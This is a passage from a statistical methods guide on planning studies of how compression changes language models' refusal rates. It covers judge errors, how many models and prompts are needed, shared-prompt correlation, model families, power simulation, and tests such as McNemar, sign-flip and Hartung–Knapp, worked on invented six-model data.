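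An evaluator can also get the right standard error by resampling whole groups. A program draws groups at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original list, then calculates the shift. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results estimates the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument* does this by treating each question and its paraphrases as a group. It also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. A study planned with such standard errors would need roughly three to six times as many independent prompts as its planner thought.

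### Several answers to each prompt

A chat model usually picks each word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so it may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At a temperature of 1.0, between 13% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, got more than one label across the five runs. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, 5% to 12% of prompts still got more than one label. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge.

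Asking each prompt several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. Miller's formula for the number of prompts is

n = (z_{1−α/2} + z_{1−β})²(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Each version has some probability of refusing a given prompt, and ω² is the variance, across prompts, of the change in that probability between versions. For versions A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a single answer around that version's refusal probability, averaged over prompts, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per prompt. With one answer per prompt from each version, the bracket equals Var(D), so a ρ_d from a single-answer pilot already includes the randomness of generation.

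In one of Miller's examples, ω² is 1/9, both σ² terms are 1/6, and there are 198 questions. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the MDE from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even with unlimited answers it would stay at about 6.6, because repetition does not reduce ω². Asking 1,980 different questions once each would take the same number of answers per version as asking 198 questions ten times, but it would lower the MDE to 4.2 points. New prompts are therefore a better use of the same amount of computation, and repetition makes sense when evaluators have run out of good prompts.

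*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared all pairs of models across many evaluations and found that the noise from generating answers usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. When it does, averaging enough answers per prompt removes more than half of the variance. To check whether this holds for a particular model, the evaluator needs a pilot with several answers per prompt, because one answer per prompt is not enough to separate ω² from the other two terms.

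Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to save computation, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 60% of the time before compression and 55% after. At a temperature of 0, both versions might refuse every time, which would hide the drop. On another prompt, a fall from 52% to 48% could turn constant refusal into constant compliance. Taking the majority label of several runs has a similar effect, so the average score measures a shift better.

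### Errors by the judge

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a language-model judge by its sensitivity and specificity. For refusals, sensitivity is the share of refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of other replies that it labels as non-refusals.

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, its errors shrink the measured shift to the true shift multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, this factor is 0.8, so a fall in refusals from 85% to 83% is measured as a fall from 83.0% to 81.4%. Detecting this smaller shift takes about 1.6 times as many prompts at the same disagreement rate. Dividing the measured shift by 0.8 corrects the estimate but also divides the standard error by 0.8, so it doesn't restore the lost power.

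A judge can also label identical replies differently. In Larsen's data, this happened in 0.4% of pairs of identical replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. At 3.6%, the judge's inconsistency alone would mean an MDE of 2.4 points on 500 prompts, even if the compressed model reproduced every reply word for word. Larsen ran this judge at its default temperature, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

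The judge's errors distort the comparison more when its accuracy differs between the two versions. Suppose a model refuses 85% of prompts both before and after compression, but phrases its refusals more clumsily afterwards, so that the judge recognizes 93% of them instead of 95%. The measured refusal rate falls by about 1.7 points even though the model refuses just as often, and with enough prompts this false drop becomes statistically significant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies such differences between models as the main risk when an evaluator applies one correction to all of them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found in simulations and comparisons of models that uncorrected confidence intervals could miss the true value every time when the judge's bias was substantial.

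Using a different judge in each round would be worse still. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 replies, and they agreed on 89.1%. One judge counted 87.0% of the replies as refusals and the other 80.4%, so switching judges between rounds would have shifted the measured refusal rate by 6.6 points.

The usual remedy is to have people label some of the replies and use those labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each version. This takes many labels. With 200 real refusals from each version and a sensitivity of about 95%, the difference in sensitivity has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too large to rule out the 2-point difference in the example. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, corrected estimates can also become unstable when the hand-labelled set is small.

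People's time is better spent reading the replies whose label changed, since only those prompts contribute to the measured shift. With 2,000 prompts and a disagreement rate of 10%, there are 200 pairs of replies to read. The readers should not know which version wrote which reply. They should also read a random sample of the unchanged pairs, because any real change the judge missed will be among those.

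## How many models are needed

With enough prompts, an evaluator can measure each model's shift almost without noise. That is sufficient for a claim about the tested models, but a claim about the wider population of models also requires testing enough of them.

### The standard error across models

In a paired study, the measured shift of model i is δ + b_i + noise. The variance of b_i is τ². The variance of the noise is σ_D²/n, where σ_D² is the variance of D, the change in the score on a single prompt, and is nearly equal to the disagreement rate. If b_i and the noise are independent, their variances add up, so the measured shifts scatter around δ with a variance of τ² + σ_D²/n. Averaging over M independent models divides this variance by M:

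SE = √((τ² + σ_D²/n)/M)

The baseline variance σ_a² is absent because each model's baseline has cancelled out of its shift. The minimum detectable effect is a multiple of the standard error:

MDE ≈ (t_{1−α/2, M−1} + t_{1−β, M−1}) × SE

The t values replace the normal values 1.96 and 0.84 because the evaluator must estimate the spread of the shifts from only M models. With nine models, the t values are 2.31 and 0.89, which sum to 3.20 instead of 2.80. With three models, they sum to 5.36.

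Adding two t values gives an approximate MDE, which is about 5% too low with three models and about 1% too low with five. This is accurate enough for most planning. When the true effect is not zero, the test statistic follows a noncentral t distribution, a skewed version of the usual one, with M − 1 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality of δ/SE. Most statistical software can calculate the exact power from this distribution.

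The table gives the MDE in points for τ = 3 points and a disagreement rate of 10%.

| Models | 100 prompts each | 500 prompts each | 5,000 prompts each | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 18 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 36 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

With nine models and 500 prompts, the MDE is 3.5 points. Using ten times as many prompts lowers it only to 3.2. Doubling the number of models instead lowers it to 2.3 and takes a fifth as many replies. The last column shows the limit set by τ/√M, which adding prompts can't lower. If τ is 3 points, detecting a 2-point shift takes at least 20 models however many prompts are used, and 24 models with 500 prompts each. The number of models needed depends heavily on τ. With 500 prompts, it is about 8 if τ is 1 point and 77 if τ is 6.

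The floor also limits power. Nine models with 500 prompts each have a 36% chance of detecting a 2-point shift if τ is 3 points, and unlimited prompts would raise that only to 42%. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials* (Raudenbush and Liu, 2000) describes the same limit for trials that compare two treatments at several clinics or schools. Power levelled off below 100% when more people were added at each of four sites, but rose towards 100% when more sites of 20 people were added.

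For a fixed-set claim, τ² drops out of the formula, so nine models with 500 prompts each have an MDE of 1.3 points instead of 3.5. Anyone who states the power of a study with several models should therefore say which claim it is for. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 200 prompts from each of six models into groups of 1,200 and reported a power above 99% for a difference of 12.8 points, but this calculation leaves out τ². The pooled test had a standard error of about 2.2 points, which corresponds to noise of about 5.5 points in each model's shift. With that much noise, six models reach 80% power for a population claim about a 12.8-point effect only if τ is at most about 7 points.

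An unpaired study needs far more models to detect the same change. Suppose the evaluator tests nine uncompressed models and nine different compressed models, and the baselines have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference is then at least 20 × √(2/9) = 9.4 points. With 16 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.99 and the MDE is about 28 points. Matching the paired study's 3.5 points would take about 500 models in each group. For the same reason, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, advise psychologists to observe each person in both conditions when they can.

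### Prompts that all the models share

The standard error formula assumes that the noise in one model's shift is unrelated to the noise in another's. This may not be true if all the models get the same prompts, as they usually do. Abbas and colleagues, for example, gave all eight models the same 520 harmful instructions.

Suppose one prompt refers to a drug by its street name, and compression makes most models less likely to recognize the name. That prompt pushes most of the measured shifts in the same direction. Averaging over more models does not remove its influence, because the prompt affects most of the new models too.

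Let κ be the correlation between two models' values of D on the same prompts. The squared standard error of the average effect is then

SE² = τ²/M + κσ_D²/n + (1 − κ)σ_D²/(nM)

The middle term does not shrink as M grows, so even a small κ matters in a large panel. With 500 shared prompts, a disagreement rate of 10% and τ = 3 points, raising κ from 0 to 0.1 increases the standard error from 1.11 to 1.18 points with nine models, and from 0.55 to 0.71 points with 36. At κ = 0.1, the standard error would still be 0.45 points with unlimited models, so the MDE could never fall below 1.3 points.

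A t-test on the models' shifts does not account for this term, because a prompt that moves all the shifts together does not increase the spread between them. The test is still valid for a claim about these particular prompts. If the evaluator extends the result to harmful requests in general, the 36-model study above will have a false-positive rate of about 12% instead of 5%.

Psychologists have the same problem when a sample of people responds to a sample of faces or words. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) shows that as more people are added to such an experiment, its power typically approaches a maximum below 100%. This maximum depends on the sample of stimuli and may be low. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 people but only 12 stimuli. A compression study usually has the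 opposite imbalance, with hundreds of prompts and a handful of models, so the sample of models usually limits its power.

Giving each model its own prompts removes the middle term. Both versions of a model still get the same prompts, so the comparison remains paired. Judd and colleagues show that such a design is more powerful than a shared list for the same number of responses per person, but it needs many more stimuli. If 30 people each respond to 15 stimuli, a shared list needs 15 stimuli and separate lists need 450. As a compromise, they suggest splitting the people into three groups of ten, each with its own list of 15, for a total of 45 stimuli.

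Giving each of nine models its own list of 500 prompts would take 4,500 prompts. Splitting the models into three groups of three, with one list per group, would take 1,500 and divide the middle term by three. However, a model's refusal rate would then depend partly on its group's list, which makes individual models harder to compare. When M is small and κ is low, the gain is hardly worth it.

An evaluator can estimate κ from a pilot with a shared list of prompts. If labels change on 10% of 500 prompts for each of two models, a κ of 0.1 means that both models' labels change in the same direction on about five more prompts than in opposite directions. Because this difference is only a few prompts, the evaluator should average the estimate over all pairs of models.

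Correlations between the models' original scores cannot substitute for κ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on questions that require a rough numerical estimate. The average errors of two models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values, so the models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. But an error that a model makes both before and after compression cancels out of D, so the correlation between errors can be high even when κ is near zero.

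### The cheapest split between models and prompts

More models lower the standard error faster than more prompts do, but they also cost more. Someone has to download each model, compress it, set up its software and check that it answers normally. Let C be this fixed cost per model and c the cost of one prompt, including the replies from both versions and the scoring. The total cost is

T = M(C + cn)

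A budget of T therefore pays for M = T/(C + cn) models. Substituting this into the formula for the standard error with κ = 0 gives

SE² = (τ² + σ_D²/n)(C + cn)/T = (τ²C + σ_D²c + τ²cn + σ_D²C/n)/T

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on n. The term τ²cn grows with n and σ_D²C/n shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the cheapest number of prompts per model:

n* = √(σ_D²C/(τ²c))

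This formula does not include the budget, so a larger budget should go entirely into more models, each with n* prompts. At n*, the ratio of prompt costs to fixed costs equals the ratio of sampling variance to effect variance. For example, if the evaluator spends three times as much on a model's prompts as on setting it up, the noise in its measured shift should have three times the variance of the true shifts. If it doesn't, a different split between prompts and models would make better use of the budget.

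Suppose τ is 3 points, the disagreement rate is 10%, and adding a model costs as much as 1,000 prompts. Then n* is 333. The table shows several ways to spend a budget equal to the cost of 12,000 prompts.

| Prompts per model | Models | MDE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 333 | 9 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 9.5 |

Any number of prompts from about 200 to 500 would work almost equally well, so the evaluator doesn't need precise values of τ or the costs. Buying thousands of prompts for a few models would be an expensive mistake. The formula for n* also ignores the t multiplier, which rises steeply below about five models. This is another reason to favour more models over more prompts. If the models share prompts and κ is positive, the best n is somewhat larger, because the middle term in the standard error shrinks only with n.

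Raudenbush and Liu reached the equivalent result for trials at several sites. In their design, half the people at each site get each treatment. They measure effects in units of the standard deviation within a treatment group, so the noise in the effect at a site with n people has variance 4/n. Replacing σ_D² with 4 gives their best number of people per site, √(4C/(τ²c)), where C is the cost of a site and c the cost of a person. If a site costs 20 times as much as a person and τ² is 0.05, the best number is 40 people per site.

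They also calculated how the cost of a site affects power, assuming a budget equal to the cost of 500 people, a τ² of 0.10 and an average effect of 0.2. When a site cost as much as 2 people, the best design had 50 sites of 8 people and a power of 43%. Raising the cost of a site to that of 20 people changed the best design to 10 sites of 28 people and reduced its power to 21%.

An evaluator who wants to know whether the shifts differ at all needs more prompts per model than the most efficient design for testing the average effect provides, because noise in the individual shifts hides their differences. The designs that Raudenbush and Liu optimized for the average effect had between 15% and 46% power to detect variance in the effect.

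They also warn that a small average benefit can hide harm at some sites when the effect varies widely between sites. *DEPART* found a similar problem when it measured how finely models split the words of different languages and how this affected their scores. A single slope for all seven models was close to zero because positive and negative slopes cancelled out, so the analysis gave each model its own slope.

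Comparing two kinds of model takes even more models. Suppose the evaluator asks whether compression affects small models more than large ones, and half the models in the panel are small. The difference between the two halves has twice the standard error of the overall average. With 18 models and 500 prompts each, the MDE is 4.7 points for the difference and 2.3 for the average effect. The tables in Raudenbush and Liu show the same factor of two, with a study having the same power to detect a difference of 0.4 between two kinds of site as it has to detect an average effect of 0.2.

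A correlation between baseline and shift is just as hard to establish with few models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* looked for a ceiling effect in six models and found a correlation of −0.16, with a confidence interval from about −0.85 to +0.70. It estimates that detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 models.

### Estimating the effect variance from a pilot

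All these calculations need a value for τ. An evaluator can estimate it from a pilot by subtracting the sampling noise from the observed variance of the shifts:

estimated τ² = s² − average of (σ_D²/n)

Here s² is the variance of the measured shifts, calculated with M − 1 in the denominator.

Suppose five models in a pilot have measured shifts of −6, −4, −1, 0 and +2 points. Their variance is 10.2 squared points. If each model answered 500 prompts with a disagreement rate of 10%, the noise has a variance of 2, so the estimate of τ² is 8.2 and τ is about 2.9 points. If each model answered only 100 prompts, the noise has a variance of 10, which accounts for nearly all the spread, and the estimate of τ falls to 0.4 points.

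The subtraction can also give a negative number. Raudenbush and Liu set the estimate to zero when this happens. Planning with an estimate of zero is risky, though, because it assumes that the number of models doesn't matter as long as there are enough prompts in total. A negative result usually means the pilot had too few models or prompts to measure τ.

Even with many prompts, five models give only a rough estimate of how much the shift varies across a wider class of models. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five models, from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten, and from about 0.8 to 1.5 times with twenty.

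In the five-model pilot with 500 prompts per model, the observed standard deviation is 3.2 points. The interval for the true standard deviation, including noise, is 1.9 to 9.2 points. Removing the noise puts τ between 1.3 and 9.1 points. To detect a 3-point average shift with 500 prompts per model, a main study would need 11 models if the pilot's estimate were exactly right, 6 if the true value were at the lower end of the interval, and 76 if it were at the upper end.

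Planning with the observed standard deviation will often produce a study that is too small. A more cautious evaluator can multiply it by 1.6, and the result will exceed the true value in about 80% of five-model pilots. In the example, this raises the number of models needed from 11 to 24. If that is too many, the evaluator can accept a larger MDE, make a narrower claim or look for better evidence about τ, such as published results for similar models and the same compression method.

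A single standard deviation across all of a pilot's replies doesn't help in choosing M, because it combines the differences between models, tasks and individual runs, which average out at different rates. Lamberti, for example, planned a study of code edits from a pilot with seven models and one run of six tasks per model, or 42 pairs of results. The average improvement in score was 0.119, with a standard deviation of 0.309 across all the pairs. From these figures, Lamberti calculated that the study needed 55 pairs per model.

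The calculation also took the effect size from the pilot. Even if the 42 pairs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would have run from about 0.02 to 0.22. Detecting an improvement at the upper end would require about 18 pairs, and detecting one at the lower end would require about 1,400.

### Related models

Many panels include several sizes or versions of the same model. Three of the eight models that Abbas and colleagues compressed were sizes of SmolLM2. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so compression may affect them in similar ways. In that case, the evaluator learns less about models in general from a second member of a family than from an unrelated model.

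The design effect for grouped prompts also applies to model families. If a family has m members in the panel and their true shifts have correlation r, the factor is 1 + (m − 1)r. For twelve models in four families of three, with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so the twelve models count as about six when the evaluator calculates the contribution of τ² to the standard error.

That number can understate the loss of power. A cautious analysis averages the shifts within each family and compares the four averages, which leaves three degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 4.16. With τ = 3 points, 500 prompts per model and a disagreement rate of 10%, the MDE is 5.4 points. It would be 3.0 points with twelve unrelated models and 3.8 with eight. Adding members to the four families cannot lower the MDE below 4.4 points, so an evaluator who can test another model should choose one from a new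 family.

The evidence on how much related models resemble each other is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. The paper estimates that the 17 models have the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters.

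In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, errors were not detectably more correlated among models from the same family than among other models.

A compression study can't use any of these figures as r, because they measure whether models get the same questions right or wrong, while r measures whether their refusal rates shift by similar amounts after compression. Two models could make almost identical mistakes and still respond differently to compression because one is larger or has more weights with extreme values. The figure of fewer than three voters would be far too low if most of what the models share cancels out when their shifts are calculated.

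Estimating r from the evaluator's own data requires several families with several models each, which few studies have. It is better to calculate the MDE for a range of values of r, such as 0, 0.5 and 0.8, and see whether the conclusion about the design changes. If it does, choosing one model from each family removes most of the uncertainty. Different companies may build on the same base model, so the evaluator should define families by shared ancestry as well as by brand.

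### Calculating power by simulation

The formulas cover a balanced study with normally distributed shifts. Judd and colleagues also provide a web calculator for designs in which both models and prompts are random samples. Models are the calculator's "participants" and prompts are its "targets". It codes the two conditions as −1 and +1, so a model's slope is half its shift. An evaluator who enters the variances directly should therefore enter τ²/4 for the participants' slopes and κσ_D²/4 for the targets' slopes.

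Simulation is more flexible. It can handle families of unequal size, different numbers of prompts per model and unusual distributions of shifts. The program creates many imaginary studies with a known effect and counts how often the planned test finds it:

1. Choose M, n, the average effect δ that the study should detect, and planning values for τ, σ_D², κ and r. List the family of each model.
2. For each family, draw a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of rτ². For each model, draw another with a variance of (1 − r)τ². Add both to δ to get the model's true shift.
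3. Draw one number with a variance of κσ_D²/n and add it to every model's shift. This represents the effect of the shared list of prompts.
4. For each model, draw a separate number with a variance of (1 − κ)σ_D²/n and add it to that model's shift. The results are the measured shifts of one imaginary study.
5. Run the planned test on these shifts, exactly as on the real data, and record whether it is significant.
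6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 10,000 times. The share of significant results is the estimated power.
7. Set δ to 0 and repeat the whole procedure. The share of significant results is now the false-positive rate, which should be close to 5%.
8. Change M and n until the power reaches 80%, then repeat with a larger τ to see how much the answer depends on it.

With 10,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The evaluator can check the program by entering nine unrelated models, 500 prompts, τ = 3 points, σ_D² = 0.10, κ = 0 and δ = 3.5 points. A t-test should then have a power of about 80%.

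The test in step 5 determines which claim the calculated power applies to. The regression in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* treats the models as fixed and has no term for τ², so it would give too many false positives in step 7 if the evaluator used it for a population claim. According to the paper, when questions come in groups, the regression needs not only a random effect for the group but also one for each question within its group, which captures the pairing.

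If few labels change, the normal distribution in steps 3 and 4 is a poor approximation. When κ is zero, the program can instead draw each prompt's D as −1, 0 or +1. For a model with a true shift of s, the probabilities are (ρ_d − s)/2, 1 − ρ_d and (ρ_d + s)/2. These give an average of s and a disagreement rate of ρ_d, as long as s is between −ρ_d and ρ_d. To include shared prompts, the program can draw prompts at random from the pilot and keep all the models' results for each prompt together.

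*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) used 10,000 simulated samples to find what differences between models its benchmark of 80 shared items could detect. It matched the variances in the simulation to those in its data and compared a paired test with one that ignored the pairing. It also repeated the paired test at a significance level of 0.05/1653 to correct for comparing every pair among 58 models.

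Simulation matters most when a few models respond far more strongly than the rest. Suppose nine models in ten do not respond to compression, while one in ten loses 20 points. The average effect is −2 points and τ is 6 points. For nine models with 500 prompts each, the noncentral t distribution gives a power of 14%, but the real power of the t-test is only about 3%. If the panel includes no strongly affected model, it has no effect to detect. If it includes one, that model increases the standard error along with the size of the average effect, so the test is still not significant.

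## Choosing a test when there are few models

A t-test can miss a real average effect when one model responds far more strongly than the rest. Other tests handle such a model differently, so p-values for the same six models can range from far below 1% to above 20%.

The table shows invented results for six models like those in the opening example. Each model answered the same 500 harmful prompts before and after compression.

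| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 5 | 3 | −0.4 |
| B | 92% | 8 | 5 | −0.6 |
| C | 85% | 12 | 6 | −1.2 |
| D | 75% | 11 | 7 | −0.8 |
| E | 60% | 18 | 6 | −2.4 |
| F | 40% | 15 | 7 | −1.6 |

In an altered version of these data, model E has 86 fewer refusals instead of 18 fewer, so its shift is −16 points. The other five models' results are unchanged. Refusals fall for every model in both versions, and the average shift is −1.17 points in the original data and −3.43 in the altered data.

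### Tests for a fixed set of models

McNemar's test is the standard test for one model. It needs only two counts, the refusals lost and the refusals gained. Its exact version is the earlier calculation, which assumes that changes in both directions are equally likely. Model E's 24 changed labels split 18 to 6, and the probability of a split at least that uneven is 2.3% under this assumption. The test supports a claim about model E on prompts like these. It is not valid if the prompts are not independent, for example because the list contains several wordings of each request.

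When many labels have changed, an approximation is good enough. The evaluator squares the difference between the two counts and divides it by their sum, which gives 12²/24 = 6 for model E. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The Python library by Chandrahas uses the exact calculation for fewer than 25 changed labels and the approximation, with a small correction, for 25 or more.

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test combines evidence from several groups, called strata. Within each stratum, it compares the number of refusals after compression with the number expected if compression made no difference. It then adds up these differences and divides the total by its standard deviation.

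The p-value depends heavily on the choice of strata. If each model is a stratum, the test treats the model's 500 replies before compression and 500 replies after it as unrelated, and the p-value for the original data is 0.24. If each stratum is one model's pair of replies to one prompt, unchanged pairs contribute nothing and the test reduces to McNemar's test on the pooled counts. Across the six models, 69 replies changed from refusals to non-refusals and 34 changed the other way, so the test statistic is (69 − 34)²/(69 + 34) = 11.9 and the p-value is 0.0006. In the altered data, the counts are 137 and 34 and the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁴.

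Both results support claims only about the models tested, because the test does not account for how much the shifts vary between models. The test also assumes that label changes in one model are unrelated to those in another, which may be false when all the models answer the same prompts.

A bootstrap over prompts avoids that second assumption. It works like the earlier resampling of groups of similar prompts, except that the program draws 500 single prompts each time and keeps all six models' results for each prompt together. The middle 95% of the resulting average shifts form a confidence interval. If the list covers several kinds of harm, a stratified bootstrap draws the original number of prompts from each kind, or from each model's list if the models have separate lists.

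For the original data, the interval would run from about −1.8 to −0.5 points if labels changed independently across models, and would be wider if the same prompts affected several models in the same direction. The method needs a reasonably long list of prompts. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated small evaluations and warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

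Resampling the six models instead of the prompts would be a poor way to support a claim about the population of models. The interval would be about 30% narrower than a t-test's, because the bootstrap underestimates the variance in small samples and does not account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

None of these tests corrects for a judge's errors. Arawjo's software, evalstats, includes versions of nine common tests that do. They use prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a small sample of human labels and adjusts the result. The software requires at least 15 human labels. Arawjo found that uncorrected judge scores can still produce false positives even when the scores are yes-or-no and the judge agrees closely with people.

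### Tests on one shift per model

The simplest way to test a claim about the population of models is to compute one shift per model and run a paired t-test on the six shifts. The test divides the average shift by its standard error, which it estimates from how much the shifts vary. That variation already includes both sampling noise and real differences in the effect between models, so the evaluator doesn't have to separate them.

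In the original data, the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.74 points and their average has a standard error of 0.30. The t value is −3.85, the p-value is 0.012 and the 95% interval runs from −1.9 to −0.4 points. In the altered data, the average loss is almost three times as large, but the standard error rises to 2.5 points. The p-value is 0.23 and the interval runs from −9.9 to +3.0.

The sign-flip test assumes that without an effect, each model would be as likely to gain a given number of points as to lose them. It does not assume a normal distribution. The program gives the six shifts every possible combination of plus and minus signs, which makes 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

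When all six shifts are negative, only two of the 64 possible sign combinations are this extreme, the observed one and its mirror image with six gains. The p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031, for both the original and the altered data. With M models, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^M.

| Models | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
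| 7 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 9 | 0.0039 |
| 10 | 0.0020 |

With five models, the test cannot be significant at the 5% level, however large the shifts are. With six, it can be significant only if all the shifts have the same sign. If model A had gained 0.4 points instead of losing 0.4, the p-value would have doubled to 0.0625.

A t-test can give p-values below these limits because it assumes that the shifts are normally distributed. For shifts of −1.0, −1.2 and −1.4 points in three models, a t-test gives a p-value of 0.009 and a sign-flip test gives 0.25. The difference comes entirely from the assumption of normality, which can't be checked with only three values.

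The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the shifts by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the gains and the losses separately. A large imbalance between the two sums is evidence of an effect. Model E has the highest rank whether it loses 2.4 points or 16, so the p-value is 0.031 in both versions. The Wilcoxon test has the same minimum p-values as the sign-flip test and also assumes that the shifts are symmetric around zero when there is no effect.

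Machine-learning researchers have used the Wilcoxon test for a similar problem, comparing two classifiers on several datasets. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) examines several tests in theory and in experiments, and recommends the Wilcoxon test for this comparison as simple, safe and robust. In a compression study, the models correspond to the datasets, and the two versions of each model correspond to the classifiers. The limit on p-values still applies when there are only a few models.

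### Why the t-test and the sign-flip test disagree

Both tests find an effect in the original data, but only the sign-flip test finds one in the altered data. The t-test assumes that shifts are normally distributed, so model E's loss of 16 points implies that they vary widely in both directions. A normal distribution with the average and standard deviation of the altered data would have about 29% of models gaining refusals. None of the six models gained any, so the upper limit of +3 points comes from the assumption of normality.

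The sign-flip test assumes that, without an effect, each model is equally likely to gain or lose refusals, however sensitive it is. Losses in all six models would therefore be unusual, even if one loss were much larger than the others. A significant result is evidence that the changes are not symmetric around zero. It supports the claim that models of this kind tend to lose refusals, but does not show how large the average loss is.

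Both tests can give the wrong result when the distribution of effects across models is skewed. Suppose nine models in ten lose 1 point and the tenth gains 9, so the average effect is zero. A random panel of six has a 53% chance of including only models that lose 1 point. If there is little sampling noise, both tests will then usually show a significant loss.

With the altered data, the evaluator could report that models tended to show losses and that the average change remains very uncertain. But the evaluator should still choose the main test, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided, before seeing the data.

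### Meta-analysis with the Hartung–Knapp correction

The t-test gives every shift the same weight. If one model answered 5,000 prompts and another only 200, the evaluator may prefer the precision weights that medical researchers use, with τ² added to each squared standard error. This method is random-effects meta-analysis. If model i has a measured shift y_i and its sampling noise has a variance of v_i, its weight is

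w_i = 1/(v_i + τ²)

The conventional version, named after DerSimonian and Laird, uses 1/√(Σw_i) as the standard error of the weighted average and 1.96 as the multiplier. This treats the estimate of τ² as exact, although τ² is hard to estimate precisely from only a few models.

The Hartung–Knapp correction, also named after Sidik and Jonkman, calculates the standard error from the observed scatter around the weighted average μ̂:

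SE² = Σw_i(y_i − μ̂)² / ((M − 1)Σw_i)

The Hartung-Knapp method also replaces 1.96 with the t value for M − 1 degrees of freedom. If all the weights are equal, this is exactly the paired t-test. Van Aert and Jackson (2019) show in *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* that the method is in general equivalent to a weighted regression that estimates only an average.

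IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, compared the conventional method with Hartung–Knapp in simulated meta-analyses of 2 to 20 trials with no true average effect. They ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings. With five trials of equal size whose true effects differed, the conventional method gave false positives in 5.7% to 12.7% of simulations, and Hartung–Knapp in 4.7% to 5.5%. With three such trials, the conventional rate reached 17.5%.

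Hartung–Knapp was less reliable when the trials had very different sizes. Its false-positive rate rose as high as 9.9% when one of the five trials was ten times as large as the others. The same problem could arise in a compression study if one model had far more prompts or far fewer changed labels than the others.

IntHout and colleagues also applied both methods to 689 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database, a collection of medical reviews. Of the 315 effects that were significant with the conventional method, 79 were not significant with Hartung–Knapp.

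In the altered version of the six-model data, the estimate of τ is about 3.0 points. The Hartung–Knapp correction raises the p-value from the conventional 0.022 to 0.26 because it uses the scatter caused by model E.

| Test | Original data | Altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled McNemar | 0.0006 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Paired t | 0.012 | 0.23 |
| Sign-flip or Wilcoxon | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Conventional meta-analysis | 0.003 | 0.022 |
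| Hartung–Knapp | 0.020 | 0.26 |

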